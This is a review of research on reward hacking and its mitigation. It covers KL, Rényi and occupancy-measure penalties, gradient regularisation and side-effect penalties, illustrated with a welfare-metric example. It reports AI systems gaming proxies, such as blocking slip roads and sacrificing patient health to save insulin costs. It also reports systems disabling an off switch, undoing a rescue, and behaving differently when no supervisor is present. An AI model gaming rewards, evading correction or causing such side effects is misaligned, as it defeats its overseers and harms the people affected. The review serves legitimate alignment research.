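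It matters a lot whether the metric's error is independent of true value. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The metric is exact for options whose true value is above 1 or below −1, but for the ordinary options between those values it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. This metric is unbiased and has light tails, but its highest scores come almost entirely from ordinary options with large positive errors, so even very strong selection can't raise average true value above 1. Kwa and colleagues use this kind of example to show that an unbiased metric with light tails isn't enough to ensure that stronger selection keeps raising true value.

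The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't prove that training will find them. With heavy tails and a fixed β, the penalised objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence will both grow, which could allow true value to grow too. They worry more about designers holding the divergence at a fixed level, as some do by adjusting β during training. A system could then keep raising its score by making rare exploits more extreme while its ordinary behaviour gets worse.

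The problem also arises without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail, picking at random among options that score above a threshold eventually yields no gain in true value as the threshold rises.

Limiting the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can distort a goal whose true values are sometimes extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that would treat large and huge losses alike if designers clipped the profits used as its reward. Average life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 is already limited, so its errors can't grow without bound. A welfare metric based on income or the money value of benefits has no such limit and is more exposed to extreme errors.

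### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) and 16,000 replies from Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on the random strings and Starling's scores on the replies both looked roughly like bell curves, so their tails were light. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on the random strings also had light tails.

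Random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so they also searched directly for strings that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary replies. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points of average reward. This gain is very small for such a large divergence, so catastrophic Goodhart didn't occur in this test.

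This is moderately good evidence about two small, old models. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The result also appears to conflict with earlier experiments, which found that heavily optimising a reward model lowers true quality. The theorem rules this out when errors are light-tailed and independent, but Kwa and colleagues think the errors aren't independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked.

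### Penalising large increases more heavily

One response is to replace KL with a measure that reacts more strongly when a rare option becomes much more common. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence, which is

1/(α − 1) × ln(sum of q_i × (p_i / q_i)^α)

for an order α above 1. As α approaches 1, it becomes KL. At α = 2, it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Higher orders give more weight to the largest increases, and in the limit only the single largest ratio counts, which is the quantity that quantilizers (systems that choose at random among the better ordinary actions) limit directly.

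With this change, the policy never picks an option scoring below a cut-off c, as with the chi-squared rule that Wachi and colleagues used. If the limit on divergence binds, the policy multiplies the reference probability of every other option by a number proportional to (s_i − c)^(1/(α − 1)). Probability then grows as a power of the score instead of exponentially. In the earlier example of rare, enormous scores, the order-2 divergence is about 11.5 when t is 1,000 and 18.4 when t is a million. Exploiting such scores therefore requires more divergence as they become more extreme, whereas the KL divergence required falls almost to zero.

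Zhang and colleagues prove that at any fixed Rényi divergence from the reference policy, the average score can exceed the reference policy's by only a limited amount. The proof covers heavy tails that fall roughly like exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, but not power laws such as 1/t³. For 1/t³, a limit on the order-2 divergence still bounds the gain, because the gain can't exceed √χ² times the scores' standard deviation, which is finite.

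The theorem limits only the score, so a policy could stay within the limit and still make people worse off. But the changed shape does help in the running example. Maximising the measured total minus β/2 times chi-squared gives an expected true total of about 13.0 at the best setting (β of about 0.73), compared with 11.4 at the best setting for KL. D still has an 11 per cent chance, and finding the best setting again requires knowing true welfare.

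Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a small reward model's scores and judged it with a stronger reward model. They made the tails heavy by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which preserves the ranking but turns a score of 2 into 256 at the eighth power. With a KL penalty, the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed as training continued. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it mostly rose and levelled off. They saw the same contrast when a model learned to produce strings of tokens that exploited a reward model, so the effect isn't limited to tails they made heavy.

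The comparison somewhat favours Rényi because β was 1 in every run. For the same change in policy, the Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL, so the Rényi runs faced a stronger penalty. Some of the benefit may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

### Resetting the reference and preferring flat optima

Any fixed reference limits how much a system can improve. An alternative is to reset the reference to the current policy every few hundred training steps. In theory, this has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(score/β), so k rounds at β produce the same policy as one round at β/k. In the running example, two rounds at β = 2 match one round at β = 1, with D at 75 per cent and a true total of 9.5.

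In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) got better results than this theory predicts. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate reward model as the true standard. The table shows how often that reward model scored a trained model's summary above a human one.

| Model | Fixed KL penalty | KL penalty with resets |
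|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, neither a fixed β nor lowering β in steps matched the resets. Once the reward stops rising within a round, further training moves the model towards flat optima, where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. The reward model was more accurate there, which Ackermann and colleagues think explains the resets' advantage. They argue that exploits tend to be sharp peaks, since a judge that gives a wrong answer full marks because of its formatting will often give a lower score if the formatting changes slightly. If true quality changes smoothly, a sharp peak in the reward is probably an error.

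Gradient regularisation searches for flat optima directly. It replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the average reward changes with the model's parameters. To estimate the effect of this penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and compares the new gradient with the first.

On a test of following instructions, gradient regularisation had higher win rates than a tuned KL penalty at all three model sizes (18.5, 29.2 and 59.2 per cent compared with 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8). The results on school mathematics are more convincing because the researchers could check the answers. A small language model judged the answers during training and supplied the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 37.5 per cent correct. It fell to 1.9 per cent with no penalty, but rose to 55.5 per cent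 with KL and 67.8 per cent with gradient regularisation. The researchers didn't tune the KL weight in the mathematics tests, so a better setting might have narrowed the gap. When a simple rule checked the answers instead, the smallest model scored lower with the KL penalty (44.2 per cent) than without any penalty (52.1 per cent).

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a flat optimum that is wrong. Coaching people's answers may be such an optimum, because many slightly different ways of coaching would all produce high scores. Their theory also assumes that actions vary continuously, which isn't true of text.

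More generally, none of these penalties can guarantee success, because each depends only on the scores and the reference probabilities, not on which scores are accurate. If C's score were the inflated one and D's were accurate, each penalty would produce the same policy as before, even though the good and bad options had swapped places. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a version of this for systems that learn from an automatic checker. They show that no correction using only the training record can guarantee, whichever answers are right, that fewer wrong answers pass the checker without also losing right ones. Penalties may still often work in practice, since errors may often be rare or sharp. But a guarantee requires extra information about the truth, which Moya and colleagues obtain by auditing some of the accepted answers.

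### When the reference policy is bad

The KL solution keeps the reference odds between any two options with equal scores, so the system inherits every fault in the reference policy that the metric doesn't detect. Suppose two versions of policy B have a measured total of 13, but one neglects children too young to survey. If staff now choose the neglectful version nine times as often as the other, the system will too, at every value of β.

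Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this in a very small language model that learned single-digit multiplication. Their checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced the wrong share of accepted answers from about 13 to 2.5 per cent, because the checker rejected that answer on other problems and the model learned to avoid it everywhere. A KL penalty with β = 0.3 removed this benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. When the same wrong answer passed on every problem, training in larger steps made it far more common, so staying near the reference would have been better. The penalty helps only if the reference policy's mix of right and wrong answers is better than the mix that training would reach without it. The model is tiny and the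 researchers planted the errors, but the inheritance of the reference policy's mix follows from the formula.

The self-defeating optimum can also incur only a small penalty if the status quo is already bad. Suppose officials already coach people's answers, so that the reference policy picks D 80 per cent of the time, B 15 per cent, C 4 per cent and A 1 per cent. Its expected true total is 9.05. With β at 2, the system picks D 97 per cent of the time and the expected total falls to about 8.2. No value of β improves on the reference, because D has both the highest score and the highest starting probability.

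The penalty also works against reform when the metric is accurate. If staff choose a far better policy only one time in a million, it must outscore current practice by nearly 14β points to become as likely to be chosen. If nobody has ever tried it, its reference probability is zero, and the system will never choose it however well it scores.

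## Penalising unusual situations instead of unusual actions

A KL penalty on actions compares what two policies do at each decision. When one decision affects the next, small differences in behaviour can add up to a large difference in the situations people end up in. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore proposes penalising the difference in situations instead.

### How small changes in actions add up

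A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each situation taking each action. Formally,

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × sum over t of γ^t × P_t(s, a),

where P_t(s, a) is the probability that the policy is in situation s and takes action a at step t. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less, while the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. A policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a) times the reward for s and a.

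Suppose a welfare office runs a weekly survey and can adopt a script that coaches people's answers. Once staff adopt the script, they keep using it. Their chance of adopting it in a given week is 0.1 per cent under the reference policy and 1 per cent under a new policy, so in any one week the two policies nearly always do the same thing. Over five years, counting all weeks equally, the office uses the script about 12 per cent of the time under the reference policy and 65 per cent under the new one.

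If weeks without the script look like policy A in the running example and weeks with it look like D, the new policy raises the average measured total from 11.0 to 15.2 and lowers the average true total from 9.8 to 8.7. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions averages 0.005 a week, so a penalty on actions would need a β of about 840 to cancel the gain in the measured total. The KL divergence between the two policies' shares of time with and without the script is 0.77, so a penalty on that divergence would need a β of about 5.5.

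Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulator of diabetes treatment. A policy that was only slightly more likely to give a little less insulin at each step left the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They also proved that for any penalty on actions that uses a standard divergence, however it is scaled, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference policy on the penalised objective but earns less true reward.

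The penalty for unusual situations equals the penalty for unusual actions when a chatbot answers one prompt at a time, because its replies don't affect which prompts arrive.

### A correlation that breaks under optimisation

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under familiar conditions. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is a self-defeating optimum with the reference policy as the status quo.

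The definition excludes absurd proxies, such as the goal with its sign reversed, but allows the proxy to be very wrong in situations that the reference policy seldom reaches. In the running example, when staff usually choose A, as in the previous section, the measured total has a correlation of 0.78 with the true total. It is still hackable, because always picking D lowers the true total from 10.6 to 8.

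Their main theorem limits the damage. Let both gains be relative to the reference policy, and let σ be the standard deviation of each reward under that policy. If the new policy never enters a situation that the reference policy never enters, then

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures.

The proof begins by rescaling both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy minus r times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can raise the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proxy gain can therefore exceed r times the true gain by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

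This suggests maximising the proxy minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²), so the penalty is stronger when the correlation is weaker. In the running example λ is about 0.98, and the best policy picks B 51 per cent of the time, C 33 per cent and D 16 per cent. Its expected true total is 12.9, and the theorem guarantees at least 12.2 without information about which score is inflated.

The guarantee depends on knowing r. A designer could estimate r by checking true welfare in a sample of ordinary decisions, which, unlike finding a proxy point, doesn't require pushing past the peak. But a sample of 100 decisions has a 37 per cent chance of containing no instance of D. The estimate of r would then be 1, the recommended penalty would be zero, and the system would always pick D.

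The guarantee can also be too weak to establish any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for every r between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards but the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain for any policy. A system that maximised the guaranteed gain might then just copy the reference policy.

### Lockdowns, traffic and insulin

Three of their five test environments resemble public policy. In the pandemic simulator, a system sets the lockdown level after seeing test results. The proxy omits the political cost of restrictions. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) report in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that optimising this proxy leads to tight restrictions even when infections are low.

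In the traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is based on total commuting time, while the proxy uses average speed. With no penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads. This raised the average speed by keeping the motorway clear, but drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely. In the diabetes simulator, the true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises low insulin costs, and the system sacrificed the patient's health to save money.

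The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and blood sugar in thousands. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
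| KL penalty on situations | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions together | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy alone did far worse than the reference policy in all three settings. Penalties on actions prevented most of that damage. They did nearly as well as the best method for traffic, but produced no real improvement on the reference for pandemic lockdowns or blood sugar. The chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together beat the reference in all three. Taking training on the true reward as the maximum, it achieved about 85 per cent of the possible improvement for traffic and blood sugar, but only 11 per cent for the pandemic. The KL penalty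 on situations did best for the pandemic, achieving 21 per cent.

On the usual task of training a language model against a reward model, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The gap between the penalties is small compared with the variation between KL runs. In a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, the chi-squared penalty on situations and actions scored 9.17, compared with 6.33 for the KL penalty on actions.

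These results compare the system with the status quo on a true reward it wasn't optimising for, so they are good evidence that the penalty can prevent a self-defeating optimum. But Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty weights for each method and reported the one with the highest true reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object that nobody could choose the weight this way in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues did find that the chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights, so the exact choice matters less.

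### Recognising an unusual situation

A system can calculate the probability of its own actions directly, but it has to estimate how unusual a situation is. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to classify examples as coming from the new policy or the reference policy. They use its output to estimate the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures, and they reduce the reward where that ratio is high. Their method, called occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), alternates between training the discriminator and the policy.

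An inaccurate discriminator weakens the safeguard. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies still entered some situations that the reference policy never reached, because the original method trained the discriminator too little. Longer training greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and diabetes simulators they detected none, but they say the discriminator may have failed to recognise rare events. If so, the system could reach a rare, harmful situation without incurring the penalty.

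They also improve the guarantee by considering every true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy and choosing the policy with the best worst-case result. In the running example, this policy picks B 62 per cent of the time, C 27 per cent and D 11 per cent. Its expected true total and its guarantee are both 13.0. The policy changes each option's probability in proportion to how far the option's score is from the average, and the true gain from such a change depends only on r, not on which scores are wrong.

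In five simulated environments, their policies beat ORPO in the worst case and stayed competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is unsurprising, since they trained the policies for it. Choosing r remains difficult. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, even though the set of possible rewards changes with r.

### Whether any penalty weight selects the good policy

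In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (June 2026), Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski tested whether an occupancy penalty could select the best policy at all. They trained three agents in each of four grid worlds. The safe agent, which served as the reference, learned in a version without the exploit. The hacking agent learned from the flawed reward, and the good agent learned from the true reward.

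They then looked for a weight λ that ranks the good policy above both others on the flawed reward minus λ times the distance from the safe policy. Write J for each policy's flawed reward and D for its distance. The good policy beats the safe one only if

λ < (J_good − J_safe) / D_good.

If the hacking policy is further from the safe policy than the good one is, the good policy beats it only if

λ > (J_hacking − J_good) / (D_hacking − D_good).

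In the running example, the staff's current behaviour is the safe policy, always picking B is the good policy, and always picking D is the hacking policy. With KL, λ would have to be both below 1.20 and above 1.85, so no weight works. With √χ², any weight between about 0.66 and 0.95 works, because D is much further from the reference under chi-squared.

The grid worlds all contain a reward that misleads the agent. In Box Moving, one tile gives a bonus for pushing a box the wrong way. Absent Supervisor has a forbidden shortcut that is penalised only when the supervisor is present. A bucket in Tomato Watering makes every tomato look watered, and a switch in Rocks and Diamonds makes worthless rocks appear valuable. The table shows how often a suitable weight existed across ten training runs.

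| How the agent chooses actions | Distance between occupancy measures | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Q | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft-Q | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Soft-Q and ε-greedy are two ways of turning the same estimates of each action's value into a policy. Soft-Q makes an action smoothly more probable as its estimated value rises. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate but acts at random 5 per cent of the time. With √χ², the choice between these policies changed the result for Box Moving from 0 to 60 per cent, so the percentages depend heavily on a detail of the test. Even where several runs each had a suitable weight, the same weight may not have worked for all of them.

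This is good evidence that an occupancy penalty often can't rank the best policy first. It is weaker evidence that the penalty leads to harm, because Opryshko and colleagues compared three finished policies and didn't train an agent with the penalty. Such an agent might settle on a fourth policy that is better than the safe one but not the best. Similarly, no KL weight ranks B first in the running example, but a system with a KL penalty can still do better than the staff. Laidlaw and colleagues' success on the tomato task is therefore compatible with these results, especially since the two teams used different versions of the task.

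Opryshko and colleagues were also arguing for a rival method. Before learning from an experience with a surprising reward, their agent forecasts how it would behave if it learned from that experience and if it didn't. It scores both forecasts using its current estimates of reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. The agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward in all four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks.

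Their method needs initial data free of exploits, though it doesn't need a trusted policy. For the grid worlds, they collected this data in versions with the exploit removed. In Tomato Watering, they also had to give the agent a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort. A government can't easily get a version of its welfare survey that nobody can manipulate, so the method may be at least as hard to apply to a welfare metric as a status-quo penalty is.

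### How good the reference policy has to be

In October 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had raised a different objection, that divergence penalties work only if the reference policy already performs well. They tested the penalties on the pandemic, traffic, diabetes and tomato tasks, using imperfect reference policies such as imitations of real lockdown strategies or of a few human drivers. They concluded that none of these policies was good enough for any of the tested penalties to work.

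Their alternative repairs the proxy. People compare the current system's behaviour with the reference policy's, and the algorithm learns a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high. Policies trained on the repaired proxies beat the reference policy in all four tasks. The method also matched or beat every competitor when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

The comparison with a penalty alone is uneven because the repair method repeatedly receives information about the true goal. The researchers simulated people's judgements from the true reward, so the judgements may have been more reliable than a real public's. But systems that combined a learned or repaired reward with an occupancy penalty received the same kind of feedback and did no better than the repair method, which makes it harder to attribute the method's whole advantage to extra information.

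Laidlaw and colleagues partly answer this objection by proving that if the reference policy is nearly optimal, a policy with a positive guaranteed gain is at least as close to optimal. This leaves much of the objection unanswered, because the result is guaranteed to be near-optimal only when the reference policy already is. Their experiments answer it better. In the blood sugar experiment, the reference policy scored −72.6, far below the −43.4 from training on the true reward, and training with the penalty still closed most of the gap.

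The average quality of the reference policy may therefore matter less than whether it sometimes reaches good situations. Suppose a better policy would spend all of its time in situations where the reference policy spends 15 per cent of its time. Then √χ² for the better policy is about 2.4. If the reference policy spends only 1 per cent of its time there, √χ² rises to about 10. So a mediocre health service with a few excellent clinics could be a usable reference.

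A bad enough status quo also breaks the assumption behind the theorem. In the earlier variant where officials already coach answers 80 per cent of the time, the measured total has a correlation of about −0.89 with the true total, so it isn't a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and their guarantee doesn't apply. But D is so common in that case that checking even a small sample of decisions against true welfare would probably reveal the negative correlation before anyone trained a system on the survey.

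## Penalising side effects against a baseline

A side-effect penalty compares the state of the world with a baseline state. This could help, for example, with a robot that earns reward for carrying a box across a room, since that reward doesn't discourage it from breaking a vase on the way. Penalties on unusual actions or situations, by contrast, compare the system with a reference policy, so they need a record of trusted behaviour.

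Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how far apart the two states are and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The idea is that people have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change that the task doesn't require is probably a bad one.

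### Measuring how much has changed

One simple penalty measures how hard it would be for the system to return to the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the system does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one.

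Their alternative, relative reachability, counts the options that the system has lost. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the best route takes and γ is a number between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the system is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is

average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

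Suppose a robot has to push a box out of its way, and γ is 1, so only whether a state can be reached matters. From the baseline it could reach 100 arrangements of the room. Pushing the box sideways leaves 90 of them reachable, and pushing it into a corner leaves 40. The penalties are 0.1 and 0.6, so the robot has a reason to push the box sideways. The simpler measure gives both pushes a penalty of 1 if the robot can't fully undo either.

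Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a related method called attainable utility preservation, which came out of work with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. The designer gives the system a set of extra goals, which can be random. Taking action a in state s then earns

R(s, a) − λ × (sum of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|) / (sum of Q_i(s, nothing)).

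R is the reward for the task. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the system could expect on extra goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal afterwards. Q_i(s, nothing) is the same figure if it did nothing at this step. The numerator measures how much the action changes the system's ability to achieve the extra goals, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the units.

For example, suppose the system could earn 10, 8 and 2 on three extra goals after doing nothing, and 10, 4 and 4 after some action. The changes are 0, 4 and 2 in size, which add up to 6. Dividing by 20, the total after doing nothing, gives 0.3. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for the action is about 0.2 points. Random goals can work because many goals depend on the same things. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, which may include the one the designer should have specified.

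Relative reachability penalises only losses, while attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. Turner includes gains because people must be able to correct the system. If people would switch the system off when it did nothing, disabling the switch would increase what the system can achieve on almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this in a small test. With the same baseline, the system disabled its off switch when either measure penalised only losses, and left it alone when either penalised all changes. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising gains can obstruct desirable change, which matters a lot for welfare.

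### How each baseline fails

The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the system starts, but the world changes even without the system. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so the system can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. The researchers call this interference. A welfare system with this baseline might likewise avoid a penalty by stopping a town from building homes it would otherwise have built.

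An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would be if the system had done nothing from the start. But it can reward the system for undoing its own good results, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose a system earns 50 points for treating a patient who would otherwise have died. In the comparison world the patient is dead, so every day the patient lives counts as a deviation. If the penalty is 1 point per day and the system runs for another 20 days, letting the patient die straight after the treatment avoids a 20-point penalty and keeps the 50 points. Krakovna and colleagues saw this behaviour in a system that took a vase off a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to fall and break.

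The stepwise baseline compares each action only with what would have happened if the system had done nothing at that step. The treatment is then penalised once, and letting the patient die afterwards does not reduce the penalty. But this baseline can miss delayed harm. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the robot did nothing at that step.

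Designers answer this by simulating two futures and comparing them, one in which the system acts now and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing at all. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that this isn't enough. A robot has to open a door to go shopping, and unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. In the simulation, the robot does nothing after opening the door, so the penalty for the broken vase falls on opening the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the new baseline, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. A hospital system that starts a patient on a drug needing regular checks would have the same problem, since it would be penalised for the danger on the first day and gain nothing by doing the checks.

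Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise baseline in 2018, but in 2020 they recommended running the baseline from the start. This gives the robot a reason to close the door but brings back the incentive to undo good results. According to Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna's group addresses that incentive by continuing to reward the system for as long as the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent undoing may also be large enough to make the system ignore side effects. Some tasks also have no clear point of completion, and a system that keeps receiving reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. The remedy suits a welfare metric measured every year, because the patient's survival keeps adding to the total, but it suits a payment for each operation much less well.

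Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that does nothing will crash, so a stepwise baseline compares each of its actions with a crash. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy, and that designing one for tasks needing continuous control is an open problem. Krakovna and colleagues (2020), by contrast, intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, however bad, because the system doesn't cause those outcomes. That division of responsibility is reasonable for a cleaning robot, but much less so for a system that runs a hospital, because that system's job is to prevent the default outcome.

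### Tests in small grid worlds

Turner tested these choices in five grid worlds, each built around one possible side effect. The system earned 1 point for finishing its task, and the hidden score deducted 2 points for the side effect. The penalty used 30 random extra goals, with λ at 0.67. The table shows which versions of attainable utility preservation reached the best outcome.

| Version | Pushing a crate into a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off switch | Undoing a rescue | Stopping a pallet meant for someone |
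|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise, without simulating the future | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

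Penalising the system against the wrong baseline made it fail the last two tests, which it passed with no penalty. This is a clear case of relocation, because the penalty removed some harms and created an incentive for another. Relative reachability, which in this test used an inaction baseline and counted only losses, failed on the off switch and the rescue. Turner attributes the difference to those two choices and expects relative reachability to pass all five tests without them.

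The full method succeeded by using a perfect model of its world and planning nine steps ahead, which is easy in a grid but impossible in a society. The test worlds also contain only failures that the researchers already knew about. A further weakness of the 2018 tests is that Krakovna and colleagues chose each penalty's weight by its performance on the hidden score, much as Laidlaw and colleagues did.

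The 2020 method rewards the system for staying able to complete possible future tasks, but only those that would also have been possible under the baseline. With exact calculations, the system avoided both interference and side effects in every world where the researchers could run them. With a neural network estimating the rewards, it interfered with the sushi in 5 per cent of episodes, compared with 64 per cent without a baseline. In a puzzle with three boxes, it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for a system with no penalty. The researchers' proof that the method gives no incentive to interfere covers only worlds without chance events.

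### SafeLife

Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli published the largest of these tests in 2020. It used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves through the grid, sees a window of 25 by 25 cells, and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect the reward.

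Thirty random goals would have been too hard to learn in a world with billions of states, so the researchers used one. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the extra goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to increase that number, then trained on the task with the penalty for 3.9 million more. The table compares the result with ordinary training using the same algorithm, PPO.

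| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

A single meaningless goal reduced side effects in all four tasks, usually with little loss of performance, which is impressive. The size of the reduction is less certain. The best result came from the task on which the researchers had tuned their settings, and in later runs on that task the penalty removed only about half of the side effects. The researchers also tested the agents in the grids used for training. They were surprised that four or eight extra goals worked worse than one. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving.

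An agent penalised more crudely, for every difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects in two of the tasks where cells stay put, but earned less reward. Where cells appear at random, it usually earned no reward, as the weakness of a starting-state baseline would suggest.

A more basic limit is that SafeLife itself defines harm as departure from an inaction baseline. It measures the distance between the green cells at the end and where they would have been if the agent had never acted, so an agent that improved a green pattern would score as badly as one that damaged it. That is fair in a game whose designers stipulate that green patterns should stay as they are, but it means the experiment can't show how the penalty treats beneficial change.

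### Side effects in language-model agents

More recent work has measured side effects in language models but hasn't tested these penalties on them. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao turned an older set of grid worlds into text. In the side-effects world, Sokoban, the agent must push a box aside to reach its goal, and some pushes can't be undone. The prompt showed the grid and the possible moves but didn't explain the task or the rewards.

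| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score, including side effects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 9.5 |

The highest possible score is about 45 on both measures. Çağatan and Zhao don't consider these gaps large compared with those in their other worlds. But in their detailed results for 20 batches of runs, the gap never exceeds 10 points and is exactly 10 in three batches. This suggests that the test deducts at most 10 points per episode. If so, the models caused a side effect in at least 64 to 95 per cent of episodes, depending on the model, which is a high rate for a task they mostly completed.

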